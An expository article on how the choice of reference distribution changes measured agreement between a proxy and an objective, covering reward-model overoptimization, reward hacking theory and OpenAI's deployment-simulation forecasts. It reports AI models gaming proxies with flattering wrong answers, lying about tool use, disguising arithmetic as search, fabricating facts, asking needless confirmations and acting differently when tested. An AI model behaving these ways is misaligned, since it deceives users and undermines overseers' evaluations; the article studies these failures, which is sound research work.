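# Choosing the reference distribution when testing whether a proxy tracks the intended objective

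## Why agreement between a proxy and an objective depends on where it is measured

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for an objective, which is what a system's designers want but usually cannot measure in every case. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning. AI developers use proxies such as the score one model gives another model's answer, the result of a safety test, and the reading of a detector attached to a model's internals. A proxy is useful to the extent that it agrees with the objective. Researchers often report that agreement as a single number, but the number depends heavily on which cases they include.

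Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among many human drivers. The objective is a short total commute time. Average vehicle speed looks like a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. But once reinforcement learning had pushed the cars toward higher average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. A policy is the model or agent that acts, treated as a distribution over its actions, and the base policy is the policy before anyone optimizes it against the proxy.

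"Speed tracks commute time" is true of one set of cases and false of another, so the statement is incomplete until someone specifies the reference distribution. This is the list of possible cases over which agreement is measured, with a weight on each. For a language model, a case normally consists of a prompt and a response. Users or test writers supply the prompts and the policy supplies the responses, so a change in either can shift the distribution.

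### Where the choice comes up

Reward model validation is the most familiar setting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In both methods, the score is the proxy and people's considered judgment is the objective. Before relying on a reward model, developers test it on a benchmark of prompts with ranked responses and count how many pairs it puts in the right order.

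Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ask which prompts and response pairs should be used to measure a reward model's accuracy. RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained. Benchmarks mostly contain off-policy responses, which come from other models or from people. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the two kinds of responses differ a lot.

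Developers also face this choice earlier, when they collect preference data. An annotator reads a query and two candidate answers and picks the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline setting, where the set of comparisons is fixed in advance, from an online one, where developers gather more comparisons as they go. The pairs of answers that annotators see determine where the reward model gets evidence about people's preferences.

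In behavioral evaluation, developers test a model and use the result as a proxy for how it behaves in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this at OpenAI. One takes a representative sample of past conversations, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The other uses prompts that staff selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The failure rate on these selected prompts does not measure the failure rate in use, so to forecast from it, Williams and colleagues had to fit a relation between past test results and later failure rates in production.

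A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it reads or writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The proxy is the probe's reading, and the objective is whether the request really is an attack. The paper tracks nine error rates for a probe, including false alarms on harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, false alarms on long samples of random traffic, and misses on attacks produced by an automated search. Four of the nine are for kinds of input that the training data did not contain.

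### Three measures, each an average over cases

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the objective. Razin and colleagues define it, for a distribution D over pairs of responses, as

accuracy(D) = the average, over pairs (y, y′) drawn from D, of 1 if proxy(y) − proxy(y′) has the same sign as objective(y) − objective(y′), and 0 otherwise.

Agreement depends on the distribution D as well as the proxy. It also depends on how ties are treated. When two responses are equal on the objective, neither order is correct, and the definition above counts a proxy as wrong if it scores them differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits accuracy into one part for unequal pairs and another for ties. The example below uses only unequal pairs.

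Correlation depends on the size of differences as well as their direction. It is the average product of the proxy's and the objective's deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The means and standard deviations are computed over the same distribution as the average product, so changing the distribution can change all of these quantities.

Counting wins and averaging scores can give opposite results on the same cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a set of preferences in which a labeler nearly always favors the answer that agrees with the user, yet the fitted reward model gives agreeing answers a lower average score because a small group of them score very low. A report of agreement between a proxy and an objective therefore needs to state how agreement was measured as well as the distribution it was measured on.

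AUROC suits classifiers such as probes. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that this probability equals the area under the ROC curve. AUROC stays the same when positives become rarer, which people often count in its favor, but it changes with the kind of negatives in the test. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) show this with image classifiers for chest disease in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*. They paired each X-ray that showed a disease with one that did not, choosing the pairs so that the patients' earlier hospital notes made the disease about equally likely in both. AUROC fell substantially, with the classifiers and positive cases nearly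 unchanged but the easier negatives removed.

### One proxy, five distributions

Suppose responses to a prompt come in four types. The proxy scores three of them perfectly and badly overrates the fourth, a wrong answer that flatters the user.

| Type | Objective | Proxy | Base policy | After mild optimization (b = 0.5) | After strong optimization (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
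| B, adequate | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| C, good | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.685 | 0.344 |
| D, flattering but wrong | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.174 | 0.647 |

Optimization here multiplies each type's probability by exp(proxy/b), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With b = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.4, 54.6 and 403, so type D grows from one response in a hundred to about one in six. With b = 0.25, type D's multiplier is nearly 163,000.

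The usual RLHF objective is the average proxy score minus b times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, where KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the exponential reweighting is the unique policy that maximizes this objective, which justifies the exponential form. A smaller b means a weaker penalty and hence stronger optimization.

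Now take two independent draws and look at pairs of different types. A and D tie on the objective, so that pair drops out. Of the five that remain, the proxy orders A–B, A–C and B–C correctly and gets B–D and C–D backwards. Each pair's weight is the product of the two probabilities. Under the base policy the correct pairs have weight

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.323

and the incorrect ones have 0.01 × (0.40 + 0.29) = 0.0069. Pairwise accuracy is 0.323/0.3299, or 98%. Under the uniform distribution, with equal weight on each type, it is three pairs out of five. The other rows follow in the same way.

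| Reference distribution | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Mean proxy | Mean objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 98% | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Uniform over the four types | 60% | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| After mild optimization (b = 0.5) | 41% | −0.34 | 2.02 | 1.50 |
| After strong optimization (b = 0.25) | 1% | −0.96 | 2.64 | 0.70 |
| Worst pair (C against D) | 0% | −1.00 | – | – |

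Counting the tied pair A–D as an error would hardly affect this. It would lower the uniform figure to 50% and move the others by a point or less. AUROC behaves like the other measures. With B and C as the positives and the two wrong types as the negatives, it equals the share of wrong answers that are type A. That share is 97% under the base policy, 50% under the uniform distribution and 7% after mild optimization.

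### What the example implies

The same proxy can look excellent, mediocre or worthless depending on which responses it is tested on, even though no score changes between the rows of the table. Two evaluators who report 98% and 1% can therefore both be right. The 98% figure is a safe guide for picking the better of two ordinary responses, but not for optimizing hard against the proxy. Someone about to do that may have no warning, since a test set of fifty responses sampled from the base policy has a 60% chance of containing no type D responses.

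Optimization can produce a real gain even when agreement measured afterward is low. In the row for mild optimization, pairwise accuracy is 41%, worse than a coin toss, and the correlation is negative. But the mean objective value rose by about half, from 0.98 to 1.50, because most of the probability that left A and B went to C. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy and correlation might wrongly conclude that optimization had done damage.

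The explanation lies in what agreement at the end point measures. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, model optimization by the same exponential reweighting, with t = 1/b as its strength. They derive an exact expression for how fast the objective rises as the policy moves away from the base:

slope of the mean objective against KL divergence = covariance(objective, proxy) / (t × variance of the proxy),

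with the covariance and variance taken under the policy as it stands at that moment. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so agreement under the current policy shows whether the next small step will help. The gain so far is the accumulated effect of all the earlier steps, most of which took place while agreement was still good. In the four-type example the covariance reaches zero at b ≈ 0.62, where the mean objective peaks at 1.53 and pairwise accuracy is about 59%. At b = 0.5 the policy has gone slightly too far, and a sensible developer would ease off a little. The mean objective doesn't fall below its starting value until b is about 0.29.

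Psychologists recognized a related problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1943, Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection test by how well it ranks the people it has already selected. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, examined a science test that Hamburg's medical school used, along with school grades, to admit 207 of 714 applicants in 2011. The test correlated 0.39 with later exam performance among admitted students, but they estimated a correlation of 0.59 for the whole applicant pool. The estimate rests on assumptions because rejected applicants never sat the later exams, though three correction methods gave results within 0.01 of one another. The correlation was lower among admitted students because selection had removed most of the low scorers, and with them much of the variation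 in scores.

The four-type example shows the same effect, since the pairs that the proxy orders correctly become rare as types A and B do. It also includes a worthless type, D, that the proxy ranks highest, and the Hamburg data show no such type. Narrowed variation by itself weakens a correlation, but type D makes it negative. With strong enough optimization, type D also eliminates the gain in the objective. At b = 0.25, the mean objective is 0.70, which is below its starting value.

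Best-of-n sampling produces the same rise and fall without any training. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 base responses gives a mean objective value of 1.70, but keeping the highest-scoring of 100 gives 0.73, because a batch of 100 contains a D about 63% of the time. These numbers are invented, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews overoptimization experiments that found the same pattern with trained reward models.

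Real training can fall short of what the formula predicts. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model directly on comparisons, the gain was about half of what the exponential reweighting would give at the same KL divergence. The example probably also overstates how quickly a rare flaw takes over. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze policy gradient methods, which RLHF normally uses. They prove that, for a simplified class of policies, wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses have almost no effect within a given length of training, because the algorithm's updates scale with how probable a response already is. The table therefore shows where the optimum lies for a given penalty, but an actual run may stop well short of it. How much a flaw matters depends on the base policy and the training procedure as well as the proxy, which makes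 a single context-free agreement figure even harder to interpret.

### Four positions

Researchers and developers have given four answers to the question of where to measure.

- Measure on broad, even coverage, with equal weight on every kind of case in a chosen list, because nobody knows in advance which kinds will turn out to matter.
- Measure on the deployment distribution, with each case weighted by how often it occurs in use, because the good and harm that a system does add up over its actual uses.
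- Measure on an adversarial distribution of cases selected because the proxy or the system is likely to fail on them, because one severe failure can outweigh a great many successes and ordinary samples will tend to miss it.
- Measure on the post-optimization distribution, the cases that a policy produces once somebody has selected or trained it to score well on the proxy, because those are the cases that the proxy brings about.

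In the example, these correspond to 60%, 98%, 0%, and either 41% or 1%, depending on the strength of optimization. The deployment distribution matches the base policy only while the base policy is in use. If developers release the optimized policy, its responses become the deployment distribution, although users still determine the prompts.

The positions differ on several questions that evidence can address. One is whether a measurement on one distribution can be corrected for another by giving more weight to the cases that are more common in the target. If it can, an evaluator who has covered every type evenly could compute the averages for other distributions afterwards, and the choice between even coverage and deployment weighting would matter much less. In the example, the correction needs only the probabilities and at least one case of D.

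Another question is whether a reward model's score on a fixed test predicts the quality of the policy that training produces. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between the two the "proxy gap". A closely related question is which policy's responses annotators should compare. Type D would appear in about one in fifty pairs from the base policy and about one in three pairs from the mildly optimized policy.

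For probes, the dispute is whether training examples written by people or other models are good enough, or whether a probe needs samples of the monitored model's own behavior. Behavioral evaluations raise a difficulty that doesn't arise in the four-type example, where each type has the same objective value wherever it appears. A language model may recognize that it is being tested and respond differently than it would to a user. A test set with exactly the right mix of prompts could then still give the wrong answer about the model's behavior in use.

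## The case for broad, even coverage

An evaluator often has to judge a proxy before anyone knows where people will use it or which policy they will train on it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives a small example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so testing the agent reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The evaluator could have caught the error only by comparing B with C, which seemed irrelevant while A was reachable.

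A new policy can expose errors in a reward, just as a new environment can. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. In a maze task, the policies trained alongside two such rewards had average returns (total reward per episode) of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same finished rewards had average returns of −27.3 and −30.7, so the rewards were nearly useless for training new policies even though they were adequate for the transitions the original policies made.

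Equal weights are also the cautious choice for an evaluator who knows nothing about the future mix of cases, because they give the strongest guarantee about error under any mix. If cases fall into k categories and the average error is e with equal weight on each, no single category can have an error above k × e, so no mix of the categories can either. With five categories and an equally weighted average of 2%, the error stays at or below 10% whatever mix users bring, as long as the kinds of cases within each category don't change. Any unequal weighting puts less than 1/k on some category and so gives a weaker guarantee.

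### EPIC, a distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. A reward function here assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ under action a. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

The first step removes reward shaping. Designers often add hints that help an agent learn: they give each state a number Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Over an endless episode these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that the agent's actions can't change. The best policies stay the same although the numbers may look very different. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself in a navigation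 task. On a scale from 0 to 1, a distance based on the raw correlation came out at 0.64. EPIC avoids this by first replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ works the same way, and whatever remains is identical for every transition.

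The second step normalizes scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The third compares the adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, which is EPIC's name for the reference distribution. A single formula does both:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards over that distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so no separate calculation is necessary. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

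Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the objective:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy, at any time step, makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. Uniform coverage keeps K finite for every policy, but K can be as large as the number of transitions. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, that is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9, no policy's return can be more than 20 below the optimum, so the bound is informative only when the EPIC distance is below about 0.000003. The bound is a good reason to cover every transition, but it gives little practical assurance.

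### How much the coverage distribution mattered

In the maze task, PointMaze, a simulated point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured how far four learned rewards were from the true one, using transitions from a policy that acted at random, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They repeated the test with two rival measures. Episode return correlation (ERC) correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches all the equivalents of one reward for the version closest to the other.

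The table compares a poor reward, inferred from demonstrations, with a good one, learned from preference comparisons. Each entry is the poor reward's distance from the true reward divided by the good reward's distance from it.

| Measure | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 | 12 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2.0 | 50 |

For each learned reward, the EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and the ranking of the four rewards never changed. The distances also predicted which rewards would do better in a maze with the wall moved, where the two with low distances produced policies with returns of −6.3 and −5.0, compared with −22.7 and −29.0 for the other two. These results suggest that the exact weights matter little when coverage is reasonably broad.

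But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat EPIC. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance was 0.017 under random coverage, 0.00005 under expert coverage and 0.397 under the mixture. Policies trained on it did terribly, averaging a return of −30.4. Yet under random coverage, Mirage had a lower EPIC distance than all four learned rewards, including one that trained a near-expert policy. Mirage is a type D case, a rare error with a high score, and EPIC's stability for the learned rewards does not protect against it. Random coverage was also uneven, because an agent that chooses actions with equal probability seldom gets around the wall.

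Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports lower EPIC distances as evidence that fine-tuning improved reward models built on vision-language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies reward functions that language models write and revise as code, and cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence that extra rounds of revision bring diminishing returns.

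### Why agreement on every distribution is too much to ask

One could try to avoid choosing weights by requiring the proxy to agree with the objective on every distribution. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show how demanding this requirement is. They call a proxy and an objective hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another on the proxy but a lower one on the objective. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, even if some policies tie on one reward and differ on the other.

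"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

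This robot has only eight possible plans. Unhackability is much harder to achieve once policies can act at random, because return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

Suppose type D is removed from the four-type example, and the proxy scores types A, B and C as 0, 1 and 3 while the objective still scores them 0, 1 and 2. The proxy orders every pair of responses correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% on every distribution. A policy that always produces B averages 1 on both the objective and the proxy. A policy that produces C 45% of the time and A otherwise averages 0.9 on the objective but 1.35 on the proxy. Optimizing the proxy could therefore replace the first policy with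 the second, even though the second does worse on the objective.

Each reward can be represented as an arrow in the space of visit counts, ignoring any part that makes no difference between policies. Let u and v be the arrows for the objective and the proxy, both scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If a policy's visit counts shift slightly in the direction u − v, the objective rises in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the proxy falls by the same amount. This quantity is zero only when the arrows point the same way. So if the policies under consideration leave room to move in every direction, any difference in direction between the arrows produces a reversal.

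Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in a finite environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still contains some policy along with every policy close enough to it. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Training that adjusts probabilities continuously does not stay within a finite list.

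Requiring agreement everywhere therefore means requiring a proxy equivalent to the objective. With any other proxy, the evaluator has to decide which disagreements matter, and an average over cases does that through its weights. The theorem doesn't establish how large a reversal is or whether training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. For example, it counts a policy that scores badly at washing dishes but solves climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a correlated proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the objective than a reference policy. This standard is more practical, but it requires choosing a reference policy.

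### Even over what?

When every case gets equal weight, the result depends on how the evaluator counts cases. In the four-type example, uniform pairwise accuracy is three pairs out of five, or 60%. Suppose the evaluator splits type A into "factually wrong" and "off topic" and keeps the same scores. The two new types tie with each other, and each forms a correctly ordered pair with B and with C. Accuracy rises to five pairs out of seven, or 71%, though neither the proxy nor any response has changed. Splitting type D instead lowers it to three out of seven, or 43%. With enough splitting, the evaluator can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100% or 0%. Accuracy under the base policy stays at 98% because the parts of a split type share its original probability.

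A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent that can only step to neighboring cells on a 10-by-10 grid has fewer than 400 possible transitions. If the evaluator weights all 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state equally, about 99% of the weight falls on transitions that can't happen.

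These impossible moves are a serious problem when the reward is learned, because the training data contain nothing like them. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, to which a learned reward could assign almost any number. In a simulated robot-arm task, they took a shaped version of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible transitions with noise. The altered reward trained a policy as good as the true reward did, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.53 under random coverage. EPIC also misranked two learned rewards, giving a smaller distance (0.165) to the one whose policy had a return of 33 than to the one whose policy had a return of 82 (0.182).

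Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to average over transitions that are possible or nearly possible, and it ordered those two rewards correctly. It does poorly where neighboring transitions all earn almost the same reward, as in PointMaze. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats rewards as equivalent whenever they order all policies the same way in a given environment. Its distances give lower as well as upper bounds on worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances correlated 0.86 with regret, against 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues adapted the averaging to samples that contain few of the possible transitions. In their grid test with moves restricted to neighboring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a raw correlation that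 did not remove shaping.

Later measures that cover only reachable transitions lose one of the original benefits of broad coverage. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions, because a transition that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment. The later measures are the better choice when the environment is unlikely to change, as with a robot arm's mechanics, but their accuracy in the old environment is less reassuring when the environment may well change.

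### Coverage as a stated choice

An evaluator can defend even coverage without claiming that there is one natural way to divide the cases. They might list the skills a model should have, or the domains it should handle, and weight them equally because a failure in any of them would be unacceptable. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, averages its domains equally, and developers make a similar choice when they assemble a broad training set for a probe. Because the list is explicit, other people can dispute it. If the evaluator sets the list before testing and publishes a score for each category, nobody can raise the average by splitting easy categories into several, and readers can apply their own weights.

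This reply answers the objection about counting, but it doesn't help with a category that nobody thought to list. An evaluator who had never considered flattery would leave out type D, test the other three types evenly and report a pairwise accuracy of 100%. The guarantee for unknown mixes would hold for every mix of A, B and C, but would fail once optimization began to produce D.

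## The case for weighting cases by how often they occur in use

An evaluator who samples from actual use doesn't have to anticipate which kinds of prompts will lead to bad answers. If one conversation in a thousand invites flattery, about one in a thousand sampled conversations will too, even if no one has thought of flattery as a problem. Someone still has to notice the bad answers in the sample.

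The main argument for this kind of sampling is about harm. The expected number of failures is

failures = volume of use × sum over kinds of case of (share of use × failure rate).

Suppose a model gets 1% of questions about medication doses wrong and 0.01% of everything else, and one message in a thousand asks about a dose. Over 100 million messages it will make about 11,000 errors, 1,000 of them about doses. Averaging the two error rates with equal weight gives 0.505%, which would imply 505,000 errors. A random sample of messages estimates the true rate directly, even if the evaluator doesn't know what kinds of messages there are or how common each kind is. Any other sample has to be corrected, which requires knowing how far each kind is over- or underrepresented.

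A developer who relies on tests built from difficult prompts can even misjudge which of two problems affects more conversations. Williams and colleagues report results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both on difficult prompts and in ChatGPT traffic. On the difficult prompts, which earlier models had handled badly, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In ChatGPT traffic, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content, at 110.2 replies per 100,000 against 13.7. For both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI published its results on difficult prompts together with estimates from a sample that resembles ordinary use.

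### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can measure a model's failure rate in use once they have released it, but they have to decide on the release beforehand. At that point a good approximation to the users' prompts already exists, in the traffic of the previous model, and only the new model's replies are missing. Williams and colleagues fill the gap in five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This is the prefix.
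2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The team applied this to four releases, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the other nine included inventing the results of a tool and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

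The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the pipeline, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes a day later. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but did not make all of them before the release. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes them simply as pre-registered.

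When a sample contains k failures, the standard error of a rate estimated this way is about 1/√k of the estimate. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies appears about 20 times in a sample of 200,000, so chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 22%, and larger errors need another explanation.

### How good the forecasts were

The team tested whether the simulated rate and the real rate moved in the same direction from one model to the next. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the team also had a test made of difficult prompts. In the 13 cases from those nine where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation gave the correct direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

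Part of the gap comes from the extremism test, on which every model scored 0.0% unsafe. The test showed no change while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000, and this accounts for three of the six misses on the difficult prompts. Without extremism, the difficult prompts score 7 of 10 and the other method scores 9 of 10. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, the two methods tie at 7 of 9 when smaller changes are also counted.

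Simulation also gives a rate directly. Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, predicted and realized rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because some behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction instead.

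The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
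| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The simulation forecast a steep fall in this behavior, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The simulation did forecast the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, which anyone who assumed no change would have missed.

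The results did not support Williams and colleagues' preregistered hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Its large loss on fabricated facts and large gain on lying about tools nearly canceled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

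The team points out that simulation did better where it mattered. It beat the assumption of no change since the last release on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and on only 3 of the other 9. But those 11 are the behaviors for which that assumption was badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which those will be. A developer can, however, see beforehand how far the forecast departs from the last release's rate. Going by the published figures, the forecast departed by at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviors, and it was closer to the truth than the old rate for four of them. So a forecast of a large change was a reason to investigate, but a poor basis for a decision by itself.

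Simulation did better in the comparison with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, it beat the forecasts fitted to past test results on six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the fitted forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

A forecast can also match the outcome when both numbers are wrong, since the same grader produces both. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 10, the measured rate is double the real one before and after release, and the forecast looks perfect. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts, one of the most common behaviors in the table, is less precise than the others.

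### Where the errors came from

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. These prefixes are exactly right, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. The difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own shows the effect of using the wrong prefixes.

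The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, even though the prefixes came from December and January and the outcomes from March. That is encouraging for using past traffic as a reference distribution. The errors caused by the environment also mean that, for a model with tools, a case includes what the tools return as well as the prompt and response, so a sample with the right prompts can still misrepresent use.

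The team suspected that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used in production, and has since replaced it. But in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and still found a median error of 1.5-fold, with several errors too large to be explained by chance. The pipeline had also changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

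Errors of this kind distort a forecast less when it compares two models run through the same simulation. Simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, against real rates of 56.0 and 63.4, so the simulation undercounted both by a similar factor. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much nearer the real rate than the team's forecast of 36.5. The adjustment makes the forecast worse for sexual content, giving 81 when the real rate was 110.2 and the unadjusted forecast was 92.1. Still, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses the same idea, forecasting changes by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old.

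#### Simulating the tools

Tools are hardest to reproduce for agents that edit files and send requests over a network. Developers often cannot reconstruct the exact state of a user's files and accounts. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

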